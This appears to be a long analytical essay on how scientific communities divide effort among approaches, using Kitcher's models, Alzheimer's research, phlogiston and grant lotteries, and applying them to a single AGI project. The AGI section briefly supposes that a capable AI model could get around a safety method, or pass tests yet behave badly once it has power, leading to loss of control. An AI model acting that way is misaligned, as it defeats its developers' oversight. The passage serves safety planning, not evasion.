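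Two amyloid antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, are now in use, but experts disagree about whether they help enough to matter. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a review of 17 trials with 20,342 people, calls the effect of such drugs on cognition after 18 months "trivial" and recommends research on other mechanisms. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports critics' reply that only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab. Twelve others tested drugs that missed their main goals, and three tested a drug that its maker later withdrew. Bart De Strooper, a dementia researcher in London, said that pooling these trials obscures therapeutic progress.

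The review's critics have a point, because a community that needs one good drug should judge an approach by its best result, not its average. But the best result is modest. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. In Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's* (2022), Ralph Nixon, who studies an alternative theory, said that claiming victory on such a result would mean using "the lowest possible bar". However, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that the benefit could persist for five years.

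The strongest challenge now comes from drugs against tau, another protein that builds up in the disease. According to *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026), people who took one of these drugs, diranersen, declined 38 percent less over 96 weeks than people who had started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same scale. But the trial missed its main goal, and by then the participants knew they were taking the drug. Higher doses did no better, and *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) describes this as unexplained. Catherine Mummery, who presented the first results in July, called them a "proof of concept" for lowering tau (Breindl, 2026, *Celia trial*).

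Alzheimer's research probably did concentrate too much on amyloid, at least in early grants and in the largest trials. If tau drugs succeed, the evidence for this will be much stronger. Nobody can say how many years the concentration set the field back, because no alternative has yet produced a clearly better treatment.

### Priestley's last defense of phlogiston

By the 1790s only a handful of chemists still hoped to save the phlogiston theory. Priestley, who had discovered oxygen without accepting Lavoisier's explanation of it, defended phlogiston until his death in 1804. Rioters destroyed his home and laboratory in 1791, and he later moved to Pennsylvania. A former patron, Lord Shelburne, paid him a pension, and relatives and friends also supported him, so he didn't need other chemists to approve of his work.

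In Kitcher's model of theory choice, persistence like this is useful because it gives the losing theory a fair test. A few elderly chemists may not have been enough to test phlogiston fairly, but it had already been the favored theory for decades.

Priestley's persistence also helped chemistry more directly, by exposing a mistake his opponents had made. He heated iron oxide with charcoal and obtained a gas that burned. Lavoisier's followers thought that such a gas must contain hydrogen, but neither ingredient had any, and Priestley used this problem to defend the mistaken phlogiston theory. In 1801 the chemist William Cruickshank showed that the gas was a compound of carbon and oxygen, now known as carbon monoxide.

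The phlogiston minority was probably worth having, even though its theory had almost no chance of succeeding. Kitcher's formula for dividing researchers leaves out the benefit of such criticism, because it counts only the chance that the long shot itself succeeds. This benefit also requires very few people, since one good critic could find the problem with the gas and ten more phlogiston chemists would have added little.

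### What kept these minorities going

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists stay with minority approaches because they hope for credit. Stubbornness and an independent income seem to have mattered more in these cases. Priestley had his pension, and du Toit had his salary from De Beers. Du Toit also had the Carnegie grant, but he would probably have continued without it because he had seen the evidence in the rocks himself.

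Neural networks survived because Hinton and others were stubborn, a Canadian institute funded the work patiently, and Bell Labs had a practical use for it. Bell Labs wanted machines that could read checks, which would be useful whatever other researchers thought of the approach.

Profit is the closest equivalent to Kitcher's prize in Alzheimer's research, since the company with the first successful tau drug would initially have that market to itself. Aumont and colleagues found that industry funded 96 percent of amyloid and tau trials after 2006, compared with 64 percent of trials aimed at anything other than amyloid, tau or neurotransmitters. But the same motive also led companies to run many large amyloid trials. They may have expected regulators to accept amyloid removal as evidence that a drug worked, which would make amyloid a safer bet than an untried target.

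### Why successful long shots are a biased sample

People remember du Toit and Hinton because their approaches won. Historians don't write about most scientists who spend their careers on a failed idea, and Priestley is an exception because he was already famous. Collections of cases therefore suffer from *selection bias*, meaning that a case's outcome affects whether it is included.

Suppose 100 communities each support a long shot and 3 of them succeed. Historians write about all 3 successes and 5 of the 97 failures. A reader who finds these eight cases might conclude that long shots succeed more than a third of the time. If 30 had succeeded, and historians had written about all 30 successes and 49 of the 70 failures, the reader would find almost the same proportion of successes, 30 out of 79. The reader therefore cannot tell from the cases alone whether the true rate is 3 percent or 30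 percent.

Scientists' own histories can make it harder to tell how likely a minority approach seemed to succeed at the time. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, Kuhn observes that textbooks written after a scientific revolution make earlier scientists seem to have worked on the problems that matter now, "partly by selection and partly by distortion". This makes a winning minority look more foresighted than it was, and its early opponents less reasonable.

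The cases can still show that a minority approach can survive for decades on very little money, and that an approach most experts have dismissed can become the main one. To learn how often this happens, someone would have to list long shots before knowing their outcomes and then follow all of them. Trial registries come close, because companies usually have to register a trial before they have its results. Guth could therefore count hundreds of failures that would never have become famous. But registries include only ideas that had attracted enough money for a trial in people.

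## What changes when a director assigns the work

Du Toit, Hinton and Priestley could keep working on minority approaches because someone paid them regardless of what most experts in their field thought. A *director*, a person or body that assigns researchers and resources to approaches, could give such people a whole team. But if the director controlled all the money and turned them down, they would have nobody else to ask for funding.

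### The case for a director

Kitcher defines the best division as the one a ruler with complete control of the scientific workforce would choose. In the usual example, 100 researchers competing for a prize divide 72 to 28, whereas the ruler would assign them 57 to 43.

That order raises the chance of success by only 2 percentage points. A director helps much more when nobody wants to move first. For example, when each approach needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, prize-seekers can get stuck at a 60 percent chance of success. A director can move 30 people to the long shot at the same time, which raises the chance to 90 percent.

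A director can also assign work without regard to who will get credit for it. The director can give people on the long shot the same pay and prospects as their colleagues, have someone repeat an important experiment even if it would bring them no fame, and stop two teams from racing to finish the same work.

### How much a mistaken director loses

Kitcher's ruler never misjudges an approach, but real directors do. In the 100-researcher example, this matters surprisingly little. Suppose a director thinks the long shot has a 10 percent chance when it really has 30. Kitcher's formula then gives

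n = (5 + ln 0.6 − ln 0.1) / 0.1 ≈ 68

so the director assigns 68 researchers to the favored approach and 32 to the long shot. The real chance of success is

0.6(1 − e^(−3.4)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.82

This is slightly below the best possible 0.83 and slightly above the 0.81 that prize-seekers reach when they know the true odds.

| Director's estimate of the long shot | Division | Real chance of success |
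|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 57 to 43 | 83% |
| 10% | 68 to 32 | 82% |
| 3% | 80 to 20 | 78% |
| 1% | 91 to 9 | 70% |
| Below about 0.4% | 100 to 0 | 60% |

Even a director who mixed up the two approaches and so divided the researchers 43 to 57 would have an 81 percent chance of success.

Prize-seekers who all give the long shot a 10 percent chance would do far worse, because none would be the first to switch to it and their chance of success would stay at 60 percent.

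An approach missing from the director's list also gets nobody. Leaving out the long shot loses 23 percentage points, while underestimating it by a factor of three loses only 1. A director in this position should therefore spend more effort looking for overlooked approaches than refining estimates of the known ones. A director will also assign nobody to the long shot if they wrongly think it depends entirely on the favored approach.

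These results depend on diminishing returns, which let 32 people achieve most of what 43 would. With Kitcher's S-shaped function, a wrong division can do almost as little harm. If an approach needs 60 people to reach its ceiling, a director who gives the long shot a 10 percent chance divides the researchers 58 to 42 instead of 54 to 46, and loses about one percentage point.

Misjudging the division does much more harm when an approach has a sharp threshold. Suppose the favored approach still has diminishing returns, but the long shot has no chance with fewer than 40 people and its full 30 percent chance with 40 or more. The best division is then 60 people on the favored approach and 40 on the long shot, which gives an 87 percent chance of success. A director who doesn't know about the threshold and assigns 32 people to the long shot gets a 58 percent chance, slightly less than if everyone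 had stayed on the favored approach. The director might also wrongly conclude that the long shot had been fairly tested.

### One judgment in place of many

When researchers choose their own work, the community can divide its effort well even if some of them misjudge the long shot. Suppose half of the 100 prize-seekers put the long shot's chance of success at 10 percent and the other half correctly put it at 30 percent. 28 of those who are right move to the long shot, and the community has an 81 percent chance of success, the same as if everyone had been right. If a director assigns the work and has overlooked the long shot, those 28 people can pursue it only by changing the director's mind.

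*Centralization and Scientific Progress* describes related evidence from biomedicine. Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans found that centralized scientific communities were less likely to produce replicable results. One possible reason is that isolated laboratories don't pick up each other's early mistakes, so more of them can find the truth independently. But this research concerns networks of scientists, which can be centralized without a director.

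Polanyi doubted that any director could know enough to assign the work well. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, a little wider than their own specialty. These parts overlap, so scientists can agree on common standards, but nobody has all the knowledge behind them.

Polanyi gave an example from Britain. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, proposed that the Royal Society list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Darwin himself called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". A year later the Society sent the universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research. One was a school of analytic chemistry, but nobody mentioned this recommendation to Polanyi, who was a chemistry professor at Manchester.

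The episode suggests that even experts find it hard to identify what their field has overlooked, and this is where a director's mistakes do the most harm. Polanyi thought it proved that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the way new fields emerge by themselves, but one failure can't prove that, especially when the committees could only make recommendations.

Polanyi didn't object to one body providing all the funding, as long as it followed scientific opinion and preferred the most promising people and subjects. That rule could easily leave a long shot without funding. He also excluded the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories from his argument, so it applies less directly to a project with a practical goal.

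### Funders already direct some of the work

Viola argues that science already has something between assignment by Kitcher's ruler and free choice by researchers. A funding agency can't order a tenured professor to change approach, but it can make one approach more attractive. Researchers on short contracts have less freedom, because their jobs often depend on a particular project.

His main example is the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose as one of its two flagship research projects. It aimed to understand the brain by simulating it on computers, starting from single neurons. In July 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it divided the money. Many neuroscientists thought a realistic simulation was premature and wanted support for research that starts from what the brain does. Viola uses the case to show how much one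 funder can affect a field's choice of method. The critics thought the Commission was spending too much on a long shot, so the case also shows that a central funder can err by taking too much risk as well as by being too cautious.

A director's choices can also have lasting effects. Because scientists find it hard to change methods, Viola recommends planning the division of labor during their training. A community that wants several approaches should have doctoral programs that teach different ones. If a director lets every program teach the favored approach, there may be nobody trained to work on the long shot ten years later.

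Researchers also learn what their funders like. Avin notes in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* that researchers have to balance what interests them against what might get funded. He cites a study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues in which grant proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and scored much worse when more than 70 percent were. Applicants who know this have a reason to make unusual ideas look more familiar, or not to propose them. A director who sees only their proposals could then think that nobody has unusual ideas. The study measured reviewers' scores, though, so it can't show how many ideas applicants held back.

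### Avin's simulations of central funding

Avin adds a central funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's epistemic landscape. His map has many more hills than theirs, with random positions, heights and widths. A map of 100 by 100 squares has 100 hills and 50 researchers, and larger maps have proportionally more of both.

Each turn is one year. A researcher stays on one square for the length of their grant, two to seven years, and adds the square's height to the community's total when the grant ends. They then apply to work on the highest neighboring square. Newcomers who start on random squares apply at the same time, and about a fifth of all applicants succeed. All researchers are equally skilled, and they don't share findings while they work.

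The value of a project can change in three ways:

- A square's height drops to zero when someone completes a project there.
- A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects nearby.
- A major discovery also creates a new hill somewhere at random.

Avin compared five ways of choosing whom to fund.

| Rule | Who gets the money |
|---|---|
| Ideal selection | Applicants on the highest squares, judged with perfect knowledge |
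| Peer review | Applicants on the highest squares within two squares of present or past projects |
| Lottery | Applicants chosen at random |
| No newcomers | The original researchers, permanently |
| Triage | Half by the peer-review rule, half by lottery among applicants too far from known work to judge |

The version of peer review in this model is generous, because reviewers know the exact value of every project close to earlier work.

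After 50 years, the choice of rule mattered a lot on maps of at least 100 by 100 squares. Ideal selection did best when completed projects lost their value but discoveries had no other effects. With all three kinds of change, the lottery and triage did about as well as ideal selection on large maps. Peer review often did worse than both because it could not fund work on a new hill far from earlier projects.

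*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of this work, found the opposite on a small map of 50 by 50 squares. There the lottery did slightly worse than peer review, because reviewers could see more of the map and the lottery did not use what they knew. On a map of 500 by 500 squares, the lottery did far better than peer review. The number of researchers grew more slowly than the map in this version, so the large map was also emptier.

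On the small map, peer review did slightly worse than funding the original researchers permanently, probably because it crowded people around the most promising projects, where one person's breakthrough made everyone else's work less valuable. A director who judges each project separately can therefore cause the same crowding as researchers who all choose the most promising approach.

Avin also varied how far reviewers could see on a map of 150 by 150 squares. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three squares beyond known work, and triage kept its lead even when they could see four or five. Peer review renewed researchers' grants more often. It also made very poor results less common when discoveries had no wider effects, but with all three kinds of change this advantage was small at best.

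These simulations compare ways of running a central funder, so they can't show whether a community would do better without one. The funder has to choose among the proposals it receives, whereas a director could order someone to explore an empty part of the map. Avin averaged only five runs for each rule in the main comparisons. The random appearance of new hills also favors the lottery, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how often real discoveries have such effects.

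### Where newcomers get their ideas

The lottery has another advantage in Avin's model. Every newcomer starts on a random square, so funding more newcomers brings in more new ideas. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that most newcomers train in existing laboratories and begin with similar projects.

Sakamoto simulated 20 researchers and varied the proportion of newcomers who came from other fields. The funder gave some of its money to the five researchers with the best recent results. It divided the rest either among five lottery winners or equally among all the researchers, which is known as *baseline funding*. Researchers who did no work for two turns in a row lost their places.

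If all newcomers came from other fields, the lottery and baseline funding did about equally well, and the best results came from awarding 60 to 80 percent of the money by competition. If all newcomers came from existing laboratories, baseline funding did much better than the lottery except in the very short run. In that case, the best share to award by competition was 60 to 80 percent at first but only 20 to 40 percent over a longer period. Baseline funding kept a clear advantage until about a fifth of newcomers came from other fields. Beyond that, the lottery did very slightly better.

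The difference comes from how long researchers in unpromising areas survive. If the funder awards 40 percent of the money by competition, Sakamoto's formula implies that a researcher who never wins any of it lasts about 3 turns on average under the lottery and 25 under baseline funding. Losing the lottery twice can end a long-shot project, just as a bad review can. A researcher who has to cross a wide valley between hills needs the longer time that baseline funding allows.

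Sakamoto assumes that half as much money buys half as much research, though he acknowledges that very small grants may buy none. If a long shot needs an expensive machine or a team of 40, a director who gives everyone an equal share may employ twenty people without giving any of them a chance of success.

### What counts as an approach

Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor: two missing dimensions of the debate*, argues that models like these are a weak basis for policy because they don't distinguish between theories, methods and whole research programs. He imagines a funder choosing between an antibiotic project and two vaccine projects for a new disease. Both vaccine projects look unpromising because the proteins they need are hard to extract. But a better extraction technique would help both of them, and other fields too. A funder who compares the antibiotic with the technique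 might therefore choose differently from one who compares the antibiotic with each vaccine.

Bedessem applies this to Avin's lottery. A project whose main result is hard to predict may still produce a technique or a measurement that other researchers clearly need. He concludes that funders know more about the value of unusual projects than Avin assumes, and that a thorough assessment might remove the need for a lottery. By-products are a good reason to look beyond a project's main aim, but Bedessem doesn't measure how often they matter. A project can also have useful by-products while its main idea remains impossible to judge.

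Bedessem also points out that some approaches complement each other. Geneticists, neuroscientists and researchers who study social conditions may each explain part of why people behave as they do. A director who wants a full explanation needs all of those parts, so Kitcher's calculation doesn't apply, because it assumes that one success is enough.

### Reserved shares

A director who distrusts their own estimates could reserve some researchers for approaches other than the favored one. In Kitcher's example, reserving 30 of the 100 researchers for the long shot gives an 81 percent chance of success, whatever the director thinks of the long shot. If the long shot is hopeless, the reserve lowers the chance of success by about 1.4 percentage points.

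The reserve is much less useful if the director can't tell which long shot should get it. Suppose there are ten long shots and only one has any chance of working, up to the usual ceiling of 30 percent. If each gets three people, the overall chance of success is 62 percent, only slightly more than with no reserve. If a long shot needs a critical mass of people, three may add nothing.

Avin's triage is the most direct test of a reserved share, but he tried only an even split. Sakamoto's results suggest that the best share depends on the field and on how long the funder is willing to wait. Avin adds that some agencies already set money aside for risky research but often award it through peer review, with different instructions to the reviewers. This may help if reviewers are too cautious, but it can't help with a project they have no way to judge.

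### Lotteries

One argument for lotteries is that peer review is already partly random. Sakamoto describes a study of Australian medical grants in which researchers resampled the reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panels. Of the 620 proposals that had received funding, only 255 were funded by every hypothetical panel. But this randomness doesn't necessarily help unusual ideas, because reviewers can disagree about many proposals and still share a bias against novel ones.

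Several funders now use lotteries to encourage novel ideas. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes three: the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which started its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation and another New Zealand program, which both changed their funding in 2017.

The British Academy uses a lottery to award small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Its Fellows first check whether applications are good enough, and about 60 percent pass. A random draw then decides which of these get money. Applications have risen from around 600 to more than 1,100 a round since the Academy introduced the draw. In the 2025–26 round, it funded 19 percent of applications, making 244 awards of up to £10,000 each.

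More people are therefore willing to apply, but that doesn't show they propose more unusual work. Proposals must pass a review before entering the draw, so a long shot that reviewers consider unsound still gets no funding. Lotteries may not save applicants much effort either, since Sakamoto cites a survey in which applicants spent as long on their proposals as before.

A lottery also makes it possible to measure what a grant achieves, because luck alone separates the winners from the losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues did this with the New Zealand lottery in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. This design tests whether money makes researchers more productive. A funder who wanted to know whether a lottery chooses better projects than peer review would have to assign some applications to each method and compare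 the results. That would take many more grants, and probably many more years if the benefits come from rare successes.

### Several independent selectors

A director could also divide the researchers among several selectors who each choose approaches separately. Suppose the director and each selector have an even chance of overlooking the long shot. If the selectors' mistakes are independent, five selectors with 20 researchers each will all overlook it only one time in 32. If just one of them notices it and puts all 20 researchers on it, the community's chance of success rises from 60 to 78 percent.

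Each selector needs to know what the others are doing. If all five noticed the long shot but each divided their 20 researchers as if nobody else were working on the problem, each would put only three people on it. Those 15 researchers would give a 75 percent chance of success, lower than if one selector had specialized.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly historical. Bell Labs and a Canadian institute helped keep neural networks alive when most of the field preferred other methods, but they were separate organizations with their own money. Nobody has tested whether selectors who all answer to one director would be as independent.

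Bedessem suggests a different way to use many people's judgment. Every scientist would choose a limited number of colleagues' projects to mark, and the projects with the best average marks would get the money. This would draw on much more knowledge than a small panel has. But it would still produce a single ranking, and if every chemist in 1787 had preferred Lavoisier's theory by a small margin, phlogiston would have received nothing. Giving each scientist a small budget to spend would protect minority views better, though it might spread the money too thinly for an approach that needs a critical mass.

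Selectors can also grow more alike over time. Viola warns that once a department has hired a Copernican, that professor is unlikely to choose a follower of Ptolemy as a colleague. Similarly, a director may appoint selectors whose judgment they already trust. If all five think like the director, the chance that they all overlook the long shot returns to one half.

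## What the models imply for a single AGI project

A single AGI project would let one group of leaders direct the most advanced AI research, at least in its part of the world. Researchers, campaigners and government advisers have proposed several versions. As of December 2026, none existed, and separate companies still built the leading models.

### Versions of the proposal

A single AGI project could be a national effort like the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program to develop AGI.

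The US government has since moved closer to the AI companies but has not put their research under one leadership. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take shares in companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, but this program uses AI to speed up science and covers 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes an administration that prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

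A "CERN for AI" would copy the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which many countries fund together. People use the phrase for quite different things. Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that the physicist Giorgio Parisi and others have suggested a European research center on this model. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, wants scientists to respond jointly to AI, not to build a laboratory for AGI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues argue that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", roughly the capable countries outside the US and China, could build frontier models. Either the European center or the partnership would add another project, so it would probably increase variety.

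Other proposals would give an international project a monopoly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI while its member states banned such work elsewhere. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, collects work in progress on a similar idea, most of which Forethought doesn't plan to continue. The project described in one of these notes, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is mainly meant to be politically feasible, to have at least a short monopoly so that it could slow down, and to keep any single country from controlling superintelligent AI. A version of the same proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, draws heavily on Intelsat, the organization through which governments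 jointly ran a network of communications satellites.

### What advocates and critics say about variety

Variety of research is a minor topic in the debate over a single AGI project. Advocates mostly hope to end the race between developers and protect models from theft, while critics mostly fear concentrated power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that people have made the same case for central control in every major technological revolution.

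Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is the most careful comparison of one project with several, but it mentions variety only briefly. Fewer projects could mean less innovation, which is one reason a central project might be slower even if it pooled everyone's computing power. Several projects could also be more efficient than one if competition produced enough innovation to make up for the duplicated work. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate either effect. They guess that centralizing is probably harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain.

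None of these sources uses Kitcher's models. The calculations below apply the models to AGI with invented numbers, so they can show which facts matter but not what those facts are.

### Training runs and smaller experiments

The case for concentration is strongest if AGI needs one enormous training run. Suppose three companies each own 33 units of computing power and the run needs 60. No company can do it alone, but a merged project can. This is the critical-mass case, with computers in place of researchers. If the run needs only 20 units, each company can do its own, and they don't need to merge.

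Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but argue that more than one could remain. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

Training a leading model doesn't yet seem to take most of the available computing power, since two companies have trained about equally good ones at the same time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 65 percent in tests by the research group Epoch AI. Training AGI might still take far more computing power than training these models.

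Research experiments are much smaller. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI research agents, lists three sample experiments that would take one H100, a widely used AI chip, between 5,815 and 20,864 hours. A data center with 100,000 of these chips could run the largest experiment about 115 times a day. If the work divides well among chips, 1 percent of the data center, or 1,000 chips, could finish it in about 21 hours. A project could therefore test many ideas about safety without delaying its main training run by much, and outside groups with a thousand chips could test many ideas too.

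But small experiments aren't a fair test of every approach. Neural networks looked unimpressive until researchers had enough data and computing power, and the same could be true of a safety method. A method can also work on a small model but fail on one capable enough to get around it. Researchers need access to the largest models to test both kinds of method.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's suggestions, meant to limit a central project's power, fits these differences fairly well. The project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which could develop them further and sell access. This would concentrate computing power on pre-training, where there may be a critical mass, and leave later choices to the companies. The models of how scientists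 should divide effort give no reason to centralize safety testing, though, because most of it is cheap enough for several groups to do separately.

### How different the approaches really are

Suppose that five teams are trying to make AGI safe and each has an even chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 97 percent.

Now suppose that all five methods rely on one assumption, which has a 60 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each team succeeds five times in six. Each team still has a 50 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 60 percent. Two teams alone would have a 58 percent chance, so the other three add less than 2 percentage points. Adding to those two a single team with an unrelated method and only a 20 percent chance of success would raise the total to 67 percent.

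Many current safety methods train a model by rewarding the answers that people or other AI systems approve of. They differ in who judges the answers, but they all assume that the judge can tell good behavior from behavior that only looks good. Researchers who study a model's internal workings don't rely on that assumption in the same way, although they make others.

Counting companies can therefore overstate how much variety a merger would destroy. The leading companies all build large neural networks, train them on much of the same text and hire from the same group of researchers. If they already use variants of one method, a merged project might lose little variety. It could even gain some by replacing three of its five similar teams with teams that try other methods. But separate companies using the same method each decide when to give it up, while a merged project would make one decision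 for all its teams.

### AI researchers

AI tools already let people do some research faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those who used the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

If AI made researchers 1.8 times as productive on every approach, Kitcher's 100 researchers would do the work of 180. The favored approach should get about 14 researchers' work more than the long shot, whatever the total, so its best share would fall from 57 percent to about 54 percent. The chance of success would rise from 83 to 89 percent. The change matters more for a small team. Ten researchers should all work on the favored approach, but if they do the work of 18, one should try the long shot.

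AI probably won't help every approach equally. Agents do best when they can check their results against a score, and an approach with a good score is likely to be the favored one. Suppose AI doubles the speed of work on the favored approach (k = 0.1 there) and does nothing for the long shot (k = 0.05). The best division is then

n = (5 + ln 0.06 − ln 0.015) / 0.15 ≈ 43

so 43 people should work on the favored approach and 57 on the long shot. The favored approach now needs fewer people to get close to its ceiling. A director who saw how productive AI had made the favored approach might do the opposite and move more people to it.

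These calculations treat AI as extra labor that people direct. If AI systems also choose what to work on, a thousand copies of one model may have much the same ideas. Kitcher's return function assumes that each new researcher has a fresh chance of succeeding where the others failed. If a thousand copies explored only as many different ideas as 20 people would, their chance of success on the favored approach would be 38 percent. A thousand independent researchers would have a chance of almost 60 percent, the maximum for that approach.

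Epoch AI's tests in the autumn of 2026 suggest that this concern is real. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye report on two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, that had to invent a new way of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time but no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither agent had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

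Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, did better by partly rebuilding the published method, but its version still performed worse than the original.

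In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues explain that in the October tests, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies.

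The invention test was hard because it compared each agent with a human success. Most people who try to invent a training method also fail, and those failures aren't published. A fairer test would give the same task to human researchers who hadn't seen the answer either.

The results may also soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. AI already produces many new results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (Hofer, 2026) counts 719 manuscripts that OpenAI had released by October 22, with computer-checked versions of about 42 percent of the main results. So AI systems can be original, at least where they can quickly find out whether an idea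 works, which is not possible in much of safety research.

Hofer also suggests that each mathematician keep a private record of corrections, failed attempts and reasons for preferring one direction, and give it to the model, so that the same model might suggest different approaches to different people. This would work much like the tailored advice in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, but Hofer hasn't yet tested it systematically. He also warns that an instruction in such a record could "repeatedly send different people toward the same fashionable ideas". A single project could use this method too, and could train several different models to do its research. But its leaders would have to value the variety enough to pay for it, whereas separate companies produce different models without trying.

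### Whether one success is enough

Kitcher's chemists need only one success. It doesn't matter which of them achieves it, but it could matter a great deal who builds AGI first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI would improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively became a world government.

A bigger prize doesn't change how Kitcher's prize-seekers divide themselves among approaches, because it multiplies the value of every approach by the same factor. But it gives them more reason to hurry. Hill and Stein found that competition made researchers finish protein structures faster and less carefully, even though they were competing only for a publication.

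Safety also differs from the search for a molecule because one team's success may not be enough. Suppose the same five independent teams each belong to a separate company. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one finds a way to make AGI safe, but only a 3 percent chance that all five do. The 97 percent figure applies if the other companies wait for the first working method and then adopt it, while the 3 percent figure applies if each company releases its own AGI without waiting and one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

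Some advocates of a single project similarly argue that every additional AGI project is another chance to build a dangerous system. This is a good argument against many releases, but not against many approaches. One project could try all five methods and release only a system that used a working one. Separate companies could do the same if a regulator stopped them from releasing anything until they had adopted a working method. Both plans require someone to recognize which method works.

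### When a false theory of safety is very costly

A theory of safety explains why an AI system will do what its developers intend. One such theory is that a model that behaves well in every test will also behave well when it has real power. Nobody can look up whether such a theory is true, so Kitcher's calculation for choosing between theories applies better than the one for finding a molecule.

In that calculation, a community that works only on a false theory gets −u₁, a loss as large as the gain from working on the true one. The loss could be much larger if a project relied on a false theory of safety and lost control of its system. Call this loss L. Putting everyone on the better-supported theory, and then relying on it, is worth

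q₁u₁ − q₂L

Dividing the researchers is still worth p·u₂, because Kitcher assumes that a divided community never settles on a false theory. The project should therefore divide its effort if

p·u₂ > q₁u₁ − q₂L

When L equals u₁, this is Kitcher's original inequality. A larger L lowers the right side and leaves the left side unchanged, which strengthens the case for dividing effort.

Suppose the better-supported theory has a 75 percent chance of being true and u₂ is half of u₁. In Kitcher's version, no value of p justifies dividing. If L is twice u₁, dividing is justified when p exceeds 0.5. If L is more than three times u₁, the right side of the inequality is negative, so the project should divide even if doing so leaves almost no chance of settling the question.

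| Chance that the better-supported theory is true | Loss above which dividing is always better |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 times u₁ |
| 75% | 3 times u₁ |
| 90% | 9 times u₁ |
| 99% | 99 times u₁ |

Someone who thinks the harm from failure would be a thousand times the benefit of success should therefore want to divide the effort, even when they are 99 percent sure the favored theory is right.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the project can wait while the dispute is unresolved. Kitcher gives an open dispute a value of 0, which is reasonable for chemists arguing about phlogiston. An AGI project might have to act before it knows the answer, because a rival is about to finish or a government has set a deadline.

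Suppose L is ten times u₁, the favored theory has a 75 percent chance and p is 0.2. Putting everyone on the favored theory and relying on it is worth −1.75u₁. A divided project that can wait gets 0.1u₁. If it can't wait and relies on the favored theory whenever the dispute is still open, it gets about −1.3u₁. Dividing still helps, but most of the benefit comes from being able to wait.

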